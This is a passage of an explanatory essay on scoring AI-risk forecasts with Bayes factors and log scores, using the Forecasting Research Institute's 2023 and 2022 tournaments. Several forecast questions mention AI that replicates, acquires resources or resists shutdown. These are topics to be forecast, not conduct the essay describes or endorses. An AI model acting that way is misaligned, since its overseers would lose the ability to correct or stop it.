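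Organizers can get the forecasts they need by asking again after each result, or by asking for a complete joint forecast at the start. Tournaments have seldom done either. The one in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, for example, stopped collecting forecasts in October 2022. But asking again is possible. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the first time its expert panel updated an answer from its opening survey, which was to a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040.

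A complete joint forecast is much harder to collect. Four yes/no questions have 16 combinations of answers, so a camp has to supply 15 probabilities, and the last follows because they must add up to 1. For 38 questions it would have to supply about 275 billion. A camp with a simple model can supply far fewer numbers. In the benchmark example, three numbers (50%, 0.9 and 0.1) determine all 15 probabilities.

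AI forecasters might fill the gap, but it is not yet clear whether they can forecast conditionally, for example by estimating how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists this first among the remaining challenges, though it reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions.

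Language models also give sets of probabilities that contradict one another. Suppose a model gives an AI system a 50% chance of passing the first benchmark and a 60% chance of passing both of the first two. A bettor can sell the model a $1 ticket on "both" for 60 cents and buy one on "first" for 50 cents. The bettor keeps at least 10 cents whatever happens, because "both" cannot pay out unless "first" does. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book. In *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), Andrews and Sarkar asked language models about events constructed from stock returns and calculated the largest guaranteed profit. They found substantial incoherence, and irrelevant details in the question could make it ten times worse.

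If a camp's probabilities contradict each other, no joint forecast fits them, so the camp's Bayesian evidence cannot be calculated. Asking one question at a time avoids this problem because any series of next-question probabilities fits some joint forecast, even if the forecaster would have contradicted itself on questions that nobody asked.

### One voice for a divided camp

The procedure needs one probability from each camp, but a camp's members will have different ones. Murphy and colleagues attribute roughly half of the total variation in their AI expert panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. People who share a view about 2100 may still disagree about next year, so a camp needs a rule for combining its members' probabilities.

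*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) begins with a meteorologist whose three weather models give a hurricane a 10%, 25% and 70% chance of hitting Miami. If these were the forecasts of three camp members, the camp could report their mean, their median or a "logarithmic pool". It would form the logarithmic pool by multiplying the members' probabilities for each answer, taking the cube root of each product (because there are three members), and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

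| Forecaster | Probability | Log score if the event happens | Log score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average member's score | 10%, 25%, 70% | −1.35 | −0.53 |
| Mean | 35% | −1.05 | −0.43 |
| Median | 25% | −1.39 | −0.29 |
| Logarithmic pool | 30.7% | −1.18 | −0.37 |

The mean scores better than the average member whether or not the event happens. This is always true unless the members agree, in which case the two scores are equal. Suppose two members gave the actual outcome probabilities a and b. The mean forecast has a likelihood of (a + b)/2. The average of the two log scores is ln √(ab), so the comparison depends on which of these quantities is larger. Squaring both and subtracting gives

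((a + b)/2)² − ab = ((a − b)/2)²

which is never negative. The same inequality between the ordinary average and the geometric average holds for any number of members.

The median has no such guarantee. In the table, it scores best if the event does not happen, but slightly below the average member if it does.

The logarithmic pool beats the members' average score by 0.17 nats in both cases. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that this advantage is always the same whatever the outcome, and that no other forecast guarantees a larger one. Before rescaling, the logarithm of the pool's number for any answer is the average of the members' log scores. Here the unscaled numbers are 0.260 and 0.587, which add up to 0.847. Dividing both by 0.847 adds the same 0.17 nats to each score.

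Combining forecasts in either way helps a divided camp more than a united one. If the event happens, a rival camp whose members all say 30% scores −1.20. That is better than the average score of the divided camp's members, but worse than the score of their mean forecast. A camp can therefore outscore its rival even when its typical member does not.

Medians can also fail to add up to 100% when a question has more than two answers. Suppose three members forecast the probabilities of no AI incident, a minor incident and a major one. The first member gives 60%, 30% and 10%, the second 30%, 10% and 60%, and the third 10%, 60% and 30%. The median for each answer is 30%, so the medians add up to only 90%. A camp that reported them would score 0.11 nats less than if it had reported the means, whatever happened. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), from a group of political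 scientists who monitor American democracy, avoids this by reporting experts' medians for single events and means when the probabilities must add up to 100%.

A camp's choice of rule for combining its members' forecasts matters most when the probabilities are very small. If nine members say 0.1% and one says 10%, the median is 0.1%, the logarithmic pool is about 0.16% and the mean is 1.09%, so one member has raised the mean more than tenfold. In a logarithmic pool, a single member who says 0% forces the whole camp to 0%, and the camp's penalty is unlimited if the event then happens. A camp has to choose its rule before the first outcome, since otherwise it could pick whichever rule turned out best.

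For Bayesian evidence, the natural choice is a mean of the members' forecasts whose weights change after each outcome. Each member counts as one possible value of θ, and the weights start equal and are updated as in the spread-out model. The camp's evidence is then the average of the probabilities that its members gave to the whole record.

Suppose the camp in the benchmark example consists of two people, one who always says 90% and one who always says 10%. If the camp takes an unweighted mean each time, it says 50% four times and gets 0.0625. If it reweights its members by their record, it gets 0.328, as before. An organizer who surveys the camp every month and averages the answers may therefore lose some of the information in the record, although members who revise their own forecasts will recover part of it.

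Reweighting also limits the damage from bad members. The camp's likelihood is at least the best member's likelihood divided by the number of members, so a camp of twenty can never fall more than 3.0 nats behind its best member, however long the contest lasts. Neyman and Roughgarden prove a related result for other ways of learning the weights, but it requires a score with bounded penalties, so it doesn't cover the log score.

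### Whether a good score supports the camp's theory

If both camps have done all this and one is well ahead, the score still measures only their forecasts, though the leading camp's members will naturally take it as support for their theory about AI.

In *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019) set three conditions for a test between two forecasters. The test should ignore who the forecasters are. Each forecaster should think it unlikely that the test will strongly favor the other. If something happens that one forecaster considered much more likely than the other did, the test should have some chance of favoring that forecaster. They prove that essentially only one test meets these conditions. It divides one forecaster's likelihood by the sum of both, which gives the posterior probability a reader who began at even odds would assign to that forecaster.

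Dawid and Vovk show that if a camp's probabilities are correct, the chance that a rival will ever lead it by 20 to 1 is at most 5%.

The camp with the better score can still be wrong. Kavaler and Smorodinsky imagine that a fair coin decides whether it rains, while one forecaster always says 60% and the other always says 10%. After ten days, five of them wet, the first forecaster leads by about 135 to 1, though its theory of the weather may still be foolish.

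Having a rival makes the test harder to fool. A calibration test of a single forecaster checks, for instance, that it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance. Kavaler and Smorodinsky recount how a charlatan who knows nothing about the weather can always pass such a test by choosing forecasts partly at random. Al-Najjar and Weinstein show in *Comparative testing of experts* that when two experts compete, a simple test can identify the informed one within a fixed time. Kavaler and Smorodinsky point out one exception, when the uninformed expert ends up making nearly the same forecasts as the informed one.

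A camp with a bad theory can use this exception. Suppose an event happens 60% of the time, camp A says 60%, and camp B's theory implies 20%. If B sticks to its theory, it loses an average of 0.38 nats per question, or 38 nats over a hundred questions. But once B knows how A forecasts, it can submit an average of the two forecasts, weighted equally at first and reweighted after each outcome. This average gives the whole record at least half the probability that A's forecasts give it, so B never trails by more than 2 to 1. Sealed submissions make copying harder when A's forecasts are difficult to predict, because B must wait to see what A has learned.

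Tests of AI forecasters face the same difficulty. Paleka and colleagues note that people had been betting since May 2023 on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025. A language model that finds the market price can match human forecasters by repeating it, so Paleka and colleagues suggest measuring how much a forecaster adds to the public forecast. The same method could compare two camps by scoring how much each improves on a forecast both can see.

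There is a good case for counting revision as success, because a theory can include instructions for learning. The camp in the benchmark example was committed from the start to forecasting 82% after one pass, so its later forecasts belong to its theory as much as its first one does. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017), in *On comparison of experts*, argue that experts should have time to fit their models to data, since anyone who has to learn an unknown rate may forecast poorly at first. They therefore study tests that depend only on long-run forecasts. Someone who only wants good forecasts for next year has even less reason to care where they come from.

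The argument against ignoring early forecasts is that they are often the ones that differ because of the camps' theories. If a test ignores them, a camp can begin with a bad theory, abandon it without saying so, and receive full credit. A camp can also abandon only the part of its theory that the questions test. Skeptics could copy the concerned camp's forecasts about benchmarks, keep their own 0.12% forecast for an existential catastrophe, and finish with almost the same score as the concerned camp. Their score would then provide very little evidence about whether the 0.12% is accurate.

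*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews forecasts about AI benchmarks that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, tracked from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record in earlier tournaments, underestimated progress. By the second year, the AI experts' forecasts had improved, while the superforecasters still expected too little progress. The improvement is a reason to trust the experts' next benchmark forecast, but it doesn't show whether they revised because of their original theory or because they extended the latest trend.

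Organizers could separate a camp's theory from its members' judgment by accepting two entries from each camp. For the first, the camp would write down a model before the contest, including how its forecasts should change after each result, and a computer would apply it without further advice. For the second, the members would forecast as they pleased. The first entry would test the theory, and the gap between the totals would show how much the members' later judgment had added. Writing the model would be the hard part, because an argument from the extinction of large mammals, or from how slowly the world usually changes, doesn't by itself give a probability that an AI system will pass a particular benchmark next year.

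## How much one resolved question can tell

If both camps give an event a 70% chance, the outcome won't favor either one, but if one camp says 70% and the other says 5%, a single outcome may decide the contest. An organizer who has both forecasts can therefore estimate in advance how much a question will reveal and how many questions the contest will need.

### Information per question

Suppose camp A gives an event the probability a and camp B gives it b. If the event happens, A gains ln(a/b) nats on B. If it doesn't, A gains ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)). Unless the forecasts are equal, one of these gains is negative. If A's probability is right, the event happens with probability a, so A's average gain is

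D(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

This is the information per question, the log Bayes factor that a camp with the right probability should expect from one answer. It is the same Kullback–Leibler divergence that gave the expected score a forecaster loses by announcing a probability they do not believe. On average, a forecaster who sincerely believes a wrong probability loses as much as one who knows the right probability and announces the wrong one anyway. If B has the right probability instead, B's average gain is D(b‖a), which is usually a different number.

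Small disagreements carry very little information. If A correctly says 65% and B says 70%, the question carries 0.006 nats of information. If B says 75%, it carries 0.025 nats, so doubling the gap roughly quadruples the information. A gap of five percentage points matters more near 0% or 100%. A correct forecast of 6% against a rival's 1% carries 0.059 nats, about ten times as much as 65% against 70%, because one camp thinks the event six times as likely as the other does.

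A lead of 20 to 1 is ln 20, or 3.0 nats. Dividing 3.0 by the information per question gives the number of similar questions after which the better camp should expect to be that far ahead.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study of the two camps also collected their short-term forecasts. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants for eight weeks in April and May (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts in a relevant field. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

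The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes, short-term questions whose answers would change their estimates of long-run risk. The participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organizers turned 33 of them into questions resolving by 2030. They asked for quick forecasts on these, of about ten minutes each, and for four other forecasts that took about an hour each. Three of the four largely overlapped with quick questions, and the fourth was about economic growth up to 2070.

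Neither side persuaded the other. The concerned began the two months with a median risk estimate of 25% and ended with 20%, while the skeptics' median barely moved, starting at 0.10% and finishing at 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said the reason was the political response to AI.

The information values in the table use each camp's median forecast as that camp's probability. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

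| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics | Bayes factor if yes | Bayes factor if no | Nats if the concerned are right | Nats if the skeptics are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 70% | 1.08 for skeptics | 1.17 for concerned | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| AI solves one of a list of famous math problems | 10% | 20% | 2 for skeptics | 1.13 for concerned | 0.04 | 0.04 |
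| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% | 1.7 for concerned | 1.2 for skeptics | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| METR finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown (quick forecast) | 40% | 1% | 40 for concerned | 1.65 for skeptics | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| METR or a similar group finds the same (one-hour forecast) | 25% | 1% | 25 for concerned | 1.32 for skeptics | 0.60 | 0.24 |
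| The US government requires testing of AI systems before release | 80% | 10% | 8 for concerned | 4.5 for skeptics | 1.36 | 1.15 |

The better camp would need about 500 questions like the one about coding to expect a lead of 20 to 1. Suppose the concerned camp's 65% is right and the questions are independent. After 518 questions, its expected lead is 3.0 nats (20 to 1), but the standard deviation is 2.5 nats, so the skeptics still have about an 11% chance of being ahead. The concerned camp would need about 1,850 questions for a 95% chance of leading by at least 20 to 1.

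Three questions like the quick one about METR would be enough on average if the concerned are right, and seven if the skeptics are. The numbers differ because a "yes" moves the score 3.7 nats toward the concerned, while a "no" moves it only 0.5 nats toward the skeptics. If the concerned are right, 40% of the answers are "yes". If the skeptics are right, nearly all the answers are "no", so their lead grows slowly.

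Together, the 33 quick questions provide an average of 6.9 nats of evidence if the concerned are right and 4.6 if the skeptics are, so the full set should put the better camp more than 20 to 1 ahead. But four of the questions account for over half of each total. The averages hold even if the outcomes are related, but related outcomes make an unrepresentative result more likely. For example, a government that requires testing will probably adopt other AI policies too.

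The forecasts themselves may be a bigger problem. When the participants spent an hour on the METR question instead of ten minutes, the concerned median fell from 40% to 25%, even though the new wording was slightly easier to satisfy. That halved the information. The change was more awkward on a question about 12 policy ideas from Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. In the quick version, the concerned gave a 65% chance that at least four would be in force in the United States by 2030, and the skeptics gave 15%. In the longer version, which required at least five, the medians were 36% and 50%. The skeptics' median more than tripled even though the requirement was stricter. If the government adopts five of the policies, the outcome will favor the concerned by 4.3 to 1 under the quick forecasts, but the skeptics by 1.4 to 1 under the longer ones.

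### Questions settled by late 2026

One question has clearly been settled, and the answer favors the skeptics. The math question required an AI system to supply, by 2030, the key pieces of a solution to at least one problem from this list: the Collatz conjecture, the unsolved problems David Hilbert posed in 1900, and the unsolved Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a $1 million prize each.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the agents showed that in these idealized equations, a smoothly driven fluid can begin to flow infinitely fast at a point. Two mathematicians in Madrid had developed the general method but had not made it work with a smooth driving force.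 The agents solved that part in 88 hours, and another AI model then translated the proof into Lean, a language for checking proofs.

A second proof followed in November. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the mathematician Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The hypothesis is on both Hilbert's list and the Millennium list, so this proof would probably have satisfied the question's wording too, but a question can resolve only once.

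The skeptics gave this event 20% and the concerned gave it 10%, so the skeptics gain by 2 to 1, or 0.69 nats. The score depends only on which camp gave the event the higher probability. This may surprise anyone who expects a leap in AI ability to vindicate the people who worry about AI, especially since Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reports that some people wonder whether the Riemann proof marks the beginning of superintelligence.

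The coding question will probably resolve "yes". Epoch AI, a research group, reports that the model Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology program of about 16,000 lines without seeing the original code. But the question requires a model to do this reliably and without bugs, which one success doesn't show. A "yes" would barely change the score between the camps, because it would favor the skeptics by only 1.08 to 1.

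Nobody can settle the superforecaster question yet, because it depends on a contest in 2030 on 100 standard questions. Claims that AI has already caught up often rely on tests that use past events. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, does not accept these tests as proof that any AI forecaster equals a superforecaster, partly because information about the answers can leak into them. The METR and testing questions also run to 2030. The METR question requires an evaluator to conclude that AI models have all three abilities, so a single case of an AI resisting shutdown would not be enough.

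The skeptics' 2-to-1 gain does not show which camp is ahead overall. The math question, like the AI milestones discussed earlier, could resolve early only as a "yes". The concerned gave the higher probability on 27 of the 33 quick questions, so a tally of early answers would usually favor them. The first clear answer happened to come from one of the three questions on which the skeptics gave the higher probability.

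### A guarantee against luck

A camp with the right probabilities may still fall behind for a while, but the chance that its rival will ever lead by 20 to 1 is at most 1 in 20. This limit is a case of Ville's inequality, and it holds however many questions the contest includes. The inequality also covers any other threshold, so the chance that the rival will ever lead by 100 to 1 is at most 1 in 100.

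The proof uses the gambler from the four-observation example, whose money always equals the Bayes factor. Suppose camp A's probabilities are right, and the gambler believes B and starts with £1. If A says a and B says b, the gambler's money is multiplied by b/a when the event happens and by (1 − b)/(1 − a) when it doesn't. The average multiplier is

a × (b/a) + (1 − a) × (1 − b)/(1 − a) = b + (1 − b) = 1

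So each bet is fair, and a series of fair bets leaves the gambler's average amount at £1. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching £20, and the chance of getting there is c. The average final amount is then at least 20c, because the gambler never goes into debt. So 20c cannot be more than 1, and c cannot be more than 1/20.

The quick METR question shows how tight the limit can be. Suppose the concerned say 40% and the skeptics say 1% on each of a series of independent questions. Six "no" answers in a row would put the skeptics ahead by just over 20 to 1. If the concerned are right, the chance of six straight "no" answers is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%.

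The guarantee lets the organizers check the score after every question and stop whenever they like. An ordinary significance test doesn't allow this, because someone who keeps checking until the result looks convincing will see too many false alarms. Dawid and Vovk suggest dividing 1 by the highest amount the gambler has reached to measure how badly the forecasts match the outcomes. A forecaster whose rival once led by 50 to 1 gets 0.02, even if the lead later shrank.

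The guarantee depends on the earlier rule that organizers write their questions before the outcomes are known. Suppose they ask many questions like the one about coding, and the concerned camp's 65% is exactly right. If the organizers publish only the questions that resolve "yes", each one multiplies the skeptics' Bayes factor by 1.08, and after 41 of them the skeptics lead by more than 20 to 1. Finding 41 such answers would take about 63 questions on average, and if the organizers keep asking, the wrong camp is certain to win eventually. The organizers may still use earlier results to decide what to ask next, as long as they don't know the answer to the new question.

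The guarantee also requires forecasts that take earlier answers into account, but the 2023 participants gave each forecast only once, and some questions overlap. Suppose the skeptics' 1% is right, METR announces its finding, and the organizers score both the quick and the one-hour version of the question. The concerned would appear to lead by 40 × 25, or 1,000 to 1. Ville's inequality caps the chance of such a lead at 0.1%, but here the chance would be about 1%, because the second answer repeats the first. If the skeptics could have updated after the first answer, they would have given the second nearly 100%, and the lead would have stayed close to 40 to 1.

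### How much the cruxes say about catastrophe

The participants were looking for questions that would change their own estimates of the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues measured this with the value of information, the average improvement that someone expects in their log score on the main question from learning the answer to a crux. Suppose a person puts the risk of catastrophe at r, and would change it to r₁ if the crux resolves "yes" and r₀ if it resolves "no". If the person gives "yes" the probability c, then

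value of information = c × D(r₁‖r) + (1 − c) × D(r₀‖r)

The function D is the same as before, but it now compares one person's estimates before and after learning the answer, without using the other camp's estimates.

One concerned participant, called Riley in the study, put the risk at 30%. Riley gave a 20% chance that at least three of five named researchers would halve their own risk estimates by 2030. The five work in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Riley would lower the 30% estimate to 15% if at least three of them halved theirs, and raise it to 33.8% otherwise. The value of information is 0.2 × 0.061 + 0.8 × 0.003, or about 0.015 nats.

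Rosenberg and colleagues compared such numbers with the value of the most informative question possible, one that would reveal whether the catastrophe will happen. That answer would be worth 0.61 nats to Riley, so the crux gives 2.4% of the maximum. It would be worth only 0.008 nats to someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, because they are already almost certain of it.

The question each participant found most valuable had a median value of 5.3% of the maximum among the concerned and 9.5% among the skeptics. A value near 5% could come from a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25%, gives a crux a 20% chance of happening, and would move to 6.2% if it did and 29.7% if it didn't. That participant would learn something but remain very unsure. When each question resolving by 2030 was instead valued across a whole camp, the highest medians were lower, at 2.4% for the concerned and 1.15% for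 the skeptics.

One reason is that 2030 is a long way from 2100. Another is that a person who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect to change their mind by much. They can give at most a 10% chance to later holding an estimate of 1% or more, because otherwise their average future estimate would be higher than their present one. The same argument limits the gambler's winnings.

The skeptics may still learn more than they expect. Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the value of each crux to the skeptics, using the concerned camp's probability that it would happen. For the one-hour METR question, the skeptics' median value rose about 120-fold. The median skeptic thought METR was very unlikely to make the finding, but would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if it did.

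The value of information and the information per question often rank the same questions very differently:

| Event by 2030 | Nats between the camps if the concerned are right | Median share of maximum value, concerned | Median share of maximum value, skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US government requires testing | 1.36 | 0% | 0% |
| METR finds dangerous abilities (quick forecast) | 1.18 | 1.74% | 0.05% |
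| Four peer-reviewed studies show AI models seeking goals such as resources or survival as a means to other ends | 0.68 | 0% | 0% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 0.32 | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 0.23 | 2.43% | 0% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 0 | 1.51% | 0.01% |

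Both camps gave a theoretical solution to alignment a 5% chance, so the answer can't separate them. Yet the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk to 2% if one were found. The testing question separates the camps most, but at least half the participants who answered it in each camp said the answer wouldn't change their estimate of the risk.

The best crux for each camp was whether people it trusts would change their minds. For the skeptics, these people were the superforecasters from the institute's earlier tournament, who included nine of the skeptics. Such questions may be useful to a participant who expects those people to respond to new evidence, but they are less useful to an outsider, who would still need to know what the evidence was.

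Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for cruxes that would bring pairs of opponents closer together. The one-hour METR question was the best of these, but the expected reduction in a typical pair's 22.7-percentage-point gap in risk estimates was only about 1 point. Most of that would come from a "no", which would slightly lower the concerned participants' estimates.

### What a testing law would say about the risk

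Suppose an onlooker begins at even odds between the camps and assumes that one of them is right about everything. The onlooker's estimate of the risk is the average of 20% and 0.12%, or about 10%. If the US government then requires testing, the Bayes factor is 8 to 1 for the concerned, whose share of the onlooker's belief rises from 1/2 to 8/9. The new estimate is

8/9 × 20% + 1/9 × 0.12% = 17.8%

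If 2030 passes without such a rule, the estimate falls to 3.7%. So the onlooker's estimate depends heavily on the answer to a question that most participants considered irrelevant to the risk.

This is consistent, because the participants answered from within their own views of the world, while the onlooker doesn't know which view to trust. The spread-out model learned in the same way. Each outcome showed which rates were plausible, even though, at any fixed rate, one outcome doesn't help predict the next. Similarly, each camp can say that a testing law has no bearing on the risk, while the onlooker can learn from the law which camp understands the world better.

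The case for the update is strongest if the forecasts on testing came from the same beliefs as the forecasts on catastrophe. They plausibly did, since a person who expects AI to become dangerous soon has a reason to expect governments to notice and act. If governments do act, a prediction based on that person's view of the next few years has come true, and the skeptics' prediction has not. An onlooker who can't judge the technical arguments may have little other evidence to use.

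But the camps may have disagreed about testing for reasons unrelated to AI. Perhaps the concerned knew more about what was being discussed in Washington, or the skeptics had learned from other tournaments that new regulation usually takes longer than people expect. In that case, the result would show which camp is better at forecasting American politics.

The onlooker can allow for this by asking how likely it is that the camp with the better forecast on testing also has the better forecast on catastrophe. The 17.8% figure assumes that it certainly does. If the chance is 75%, a testing law raises the estimate from 10% to about 14%, and if it is 60%, to about 12%. At 50%, the law makes no difference. The size of the update therefore depends on whether short-run accuracy correlates with any particular view of long-run risk, which cannot be determined from the forecasts in this study.

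A testing law could also be good news. One skeptic expected a low risk partly because of "Pre-ASI safety through testing, security and restrictions", where ASI means artificial superintelligence. If the government requires testing, that skeptic's argument looks stronger, although the skeptics lose points for having given the rule only a 10% chance. Several of the concerned had lowered their risk estimates when governments began to take AI seriously. But Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a new regulation may be a sign that AI has developed in worrying ways, so a law that makes AI safer could arrive together with evidence that the danger is greater than people thought.

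The math question shows how strange the full update can be. The skeptics' 2-to-1 gain leaves the concerned with a third of the onlooker's belief, so the estimated risk falls from 10% to 6.7%. The onlooker would have become much less worried about AI because AI solved one of the hardest problems in mathematics. The median concerned participant expected a proportionally smaller drop after such a success, from 24% to 20%, and the median skeptic expected to be slightly more worried.

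For a testing law, the objections seem stronger than the case for the full update. The 80% and 10% were quick forecasts by small groups, and the forecasts on the 12 policy ideas changed completely when the participants had more time. An onlooker with no other information should probably move a little toward the concerned camp's view after a "yes", but 18% is too high.

The METR question is a better guide to the risk because the onlooker doesn't have to rely only on the camps' records. A "yes" would favor the concerned by 25 to 1 on the longer forecasts, and nearly all the skeptics agreed that the finding itself would be a reason to worry. Some of the concerned thought it would mean that dangerous AI was arriving sooner, while others would be reassured that the evaluators had caught the problem in time.

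## What happened when near-term forecasts were scored

Most of the questions from the 2023 study will stay open until 2030, but 38 questions from an earlier, larger contest had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute ran that contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, between June and October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about the end of the century.

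*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the tournament worked. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organizers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and everyone forecast again. Accurate forecasts on the questions about 2024 and 2030 could win prizes, payable after those dates. For the long-range questions, the institute tested bonuses for people who wrote persuasive arguments and correctly predicted what other participants would say.

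Few participants changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the chance of human extinction at 6%, from all causes. The median superforecaster's estimates were 9% and 1%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI.

### A lead of 65 to 1

Language models did much better than either group expected on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). AI systems also surprised both groups by reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to these results.

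| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio | Experts' lead so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 | 2.3 to 1 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 | 8.0 to 1 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 | 17 to 1 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 | 65 to 1 |

The experts' log scores add up to −6.2 and the superforecasters' to −10.4, so the experts lead by 4.2 nats. An onlooker who began at even odds between the two groups would now be 98% confident in the experts. The experts came closer on every question, and both groups made their forecasts almost three years before the last result, so this looks like the kind of evidence a running score is supposed to provide.

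But the calculation is wrong in several ways. Multiplying the separate forecasts treats the four results as independent, but better language models raise the scores on all four tests. How much this shrinks the lead depends on how closely each group thought the results were connected. The probability of all four happening can't be higher than the probability of the least likely one, the Olympiad medal, so the experts' joint forecast could have been as high as 8.6% and the superforecasters' as high as 2.3%. The joint forecasts would be that high if each group thought the medal would come only if the other three results did too.

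| How the experts saw the four results | How the superforecasters saw them | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | Experts by 65 to 1 |
| A package | A package | Experts by 3.7 to 1 |
| A package | Independent | Experts by 2,800 to 1 |
| Independent | A package | Superforecasters by 11 to 1 |

Every row is consistent with the published probabilities. The bottom two are unlikely, since they require the groups to have had opposite ideas about how AI improves. If their ideas were similar, the lead is probably between 3.7 to 1 and 65 to 1.

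The individual ratios are also uncertain. The institute's summary gives one figure per group without specifying whether it is a mean or a median, and for small probabilities this can change a ratio several times over. A more serious problem is that the benchmark probabilities probably cover ranges set by the outcome, which favors whoever expected more progress. Forecasters had to predict a score, and 43.5% is too high a probability for one exact score. The published probabilities must therefore cover a range of results, presumably everything at least as good as what happened.

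Suppose AI progress can be slow, moderate or fast. A hopeful group assigns these outcomes probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%, and a cautious group assigns them 50%, 40% and 10%.

| Progress | Bayes factor from the result itself | Ratio of the chances of "at least this much" |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2.5 for the cautious | 1 (both said 100%) |
| Moderate | 1 (both said 40%) | 1.6 for the hopeful (80% against 50%) |
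| Fast | 4 for the hopeful | 4 for the hopeful (40% against 10%) |

In the last column the cautious group can never win. The guarantee against luck fails too. If the cautious group's probabilities are right, a gambler who backs the hopeful group should on average break even, but with these ratios the average multiplier is

0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 1.6 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.54

Over a long series of such questions, the hopeful group would gain a very large lead even though it was wrong. An organizer can prevent this by fixing the cut-offs before the contest, for example by asking in 2022 for the chance of a score above 80%. The published ratios are not Bayes factors, but they still have some value, because the two methods tend to agree on results that both groups thought unusually good, as in the bottom row.

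### The questions left out of the calculation

The four AI results stand out because they were surprising, and anyone who searches 38 answers for surprises can find a large lead. Suppose each question had favored one group or the other by 2.84 to 1, at random. About 19 would have favored the experts, and multiplying the odds from any four of those would give the experts a lead of 65 to 1. Any four of the rest would give the superforecasters the same lead.

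Looking only at AI questions is defensible, since AI is what the camps disagree about, but an organizer who wanted to do so should have said so in 2022 and then counted every AI question. The resolved questions included indicators of AI progress beyond these four, along with questions about bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts.

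The superforecasters would need to win each of these two questions by about 8 to 1 to cancel a lead of 65 to 1. We can't tell from the medians alone whether they did, because the Bayes factor also depends on how confident each group was. Suppose each group's forecast for captured carbon was a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with about a two-thirds chance that the true amount lay within a factor of 2 of the group's median. The carbon question, which has nothing to do with AI, would then favor the superforecasters by about 140 to 1, enough to reverse the result on its own. If both groups had allowed for a factor of 10 instead, it would favor the superforecasters by only 1.6 to 1 and leave the result almost unchanged.

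Even a sound win for the experts would not show that the concerned camp forecasts better, because the two groups only partly overlap. Among the experts, 42% had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. But many experts were there for their knowledge of other dangers. About half of the experts also dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may not be typical of experts either. Comparing the camps requires grouping people by their estimates of the risk, whatever their profession.

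### The results for all 38 questions

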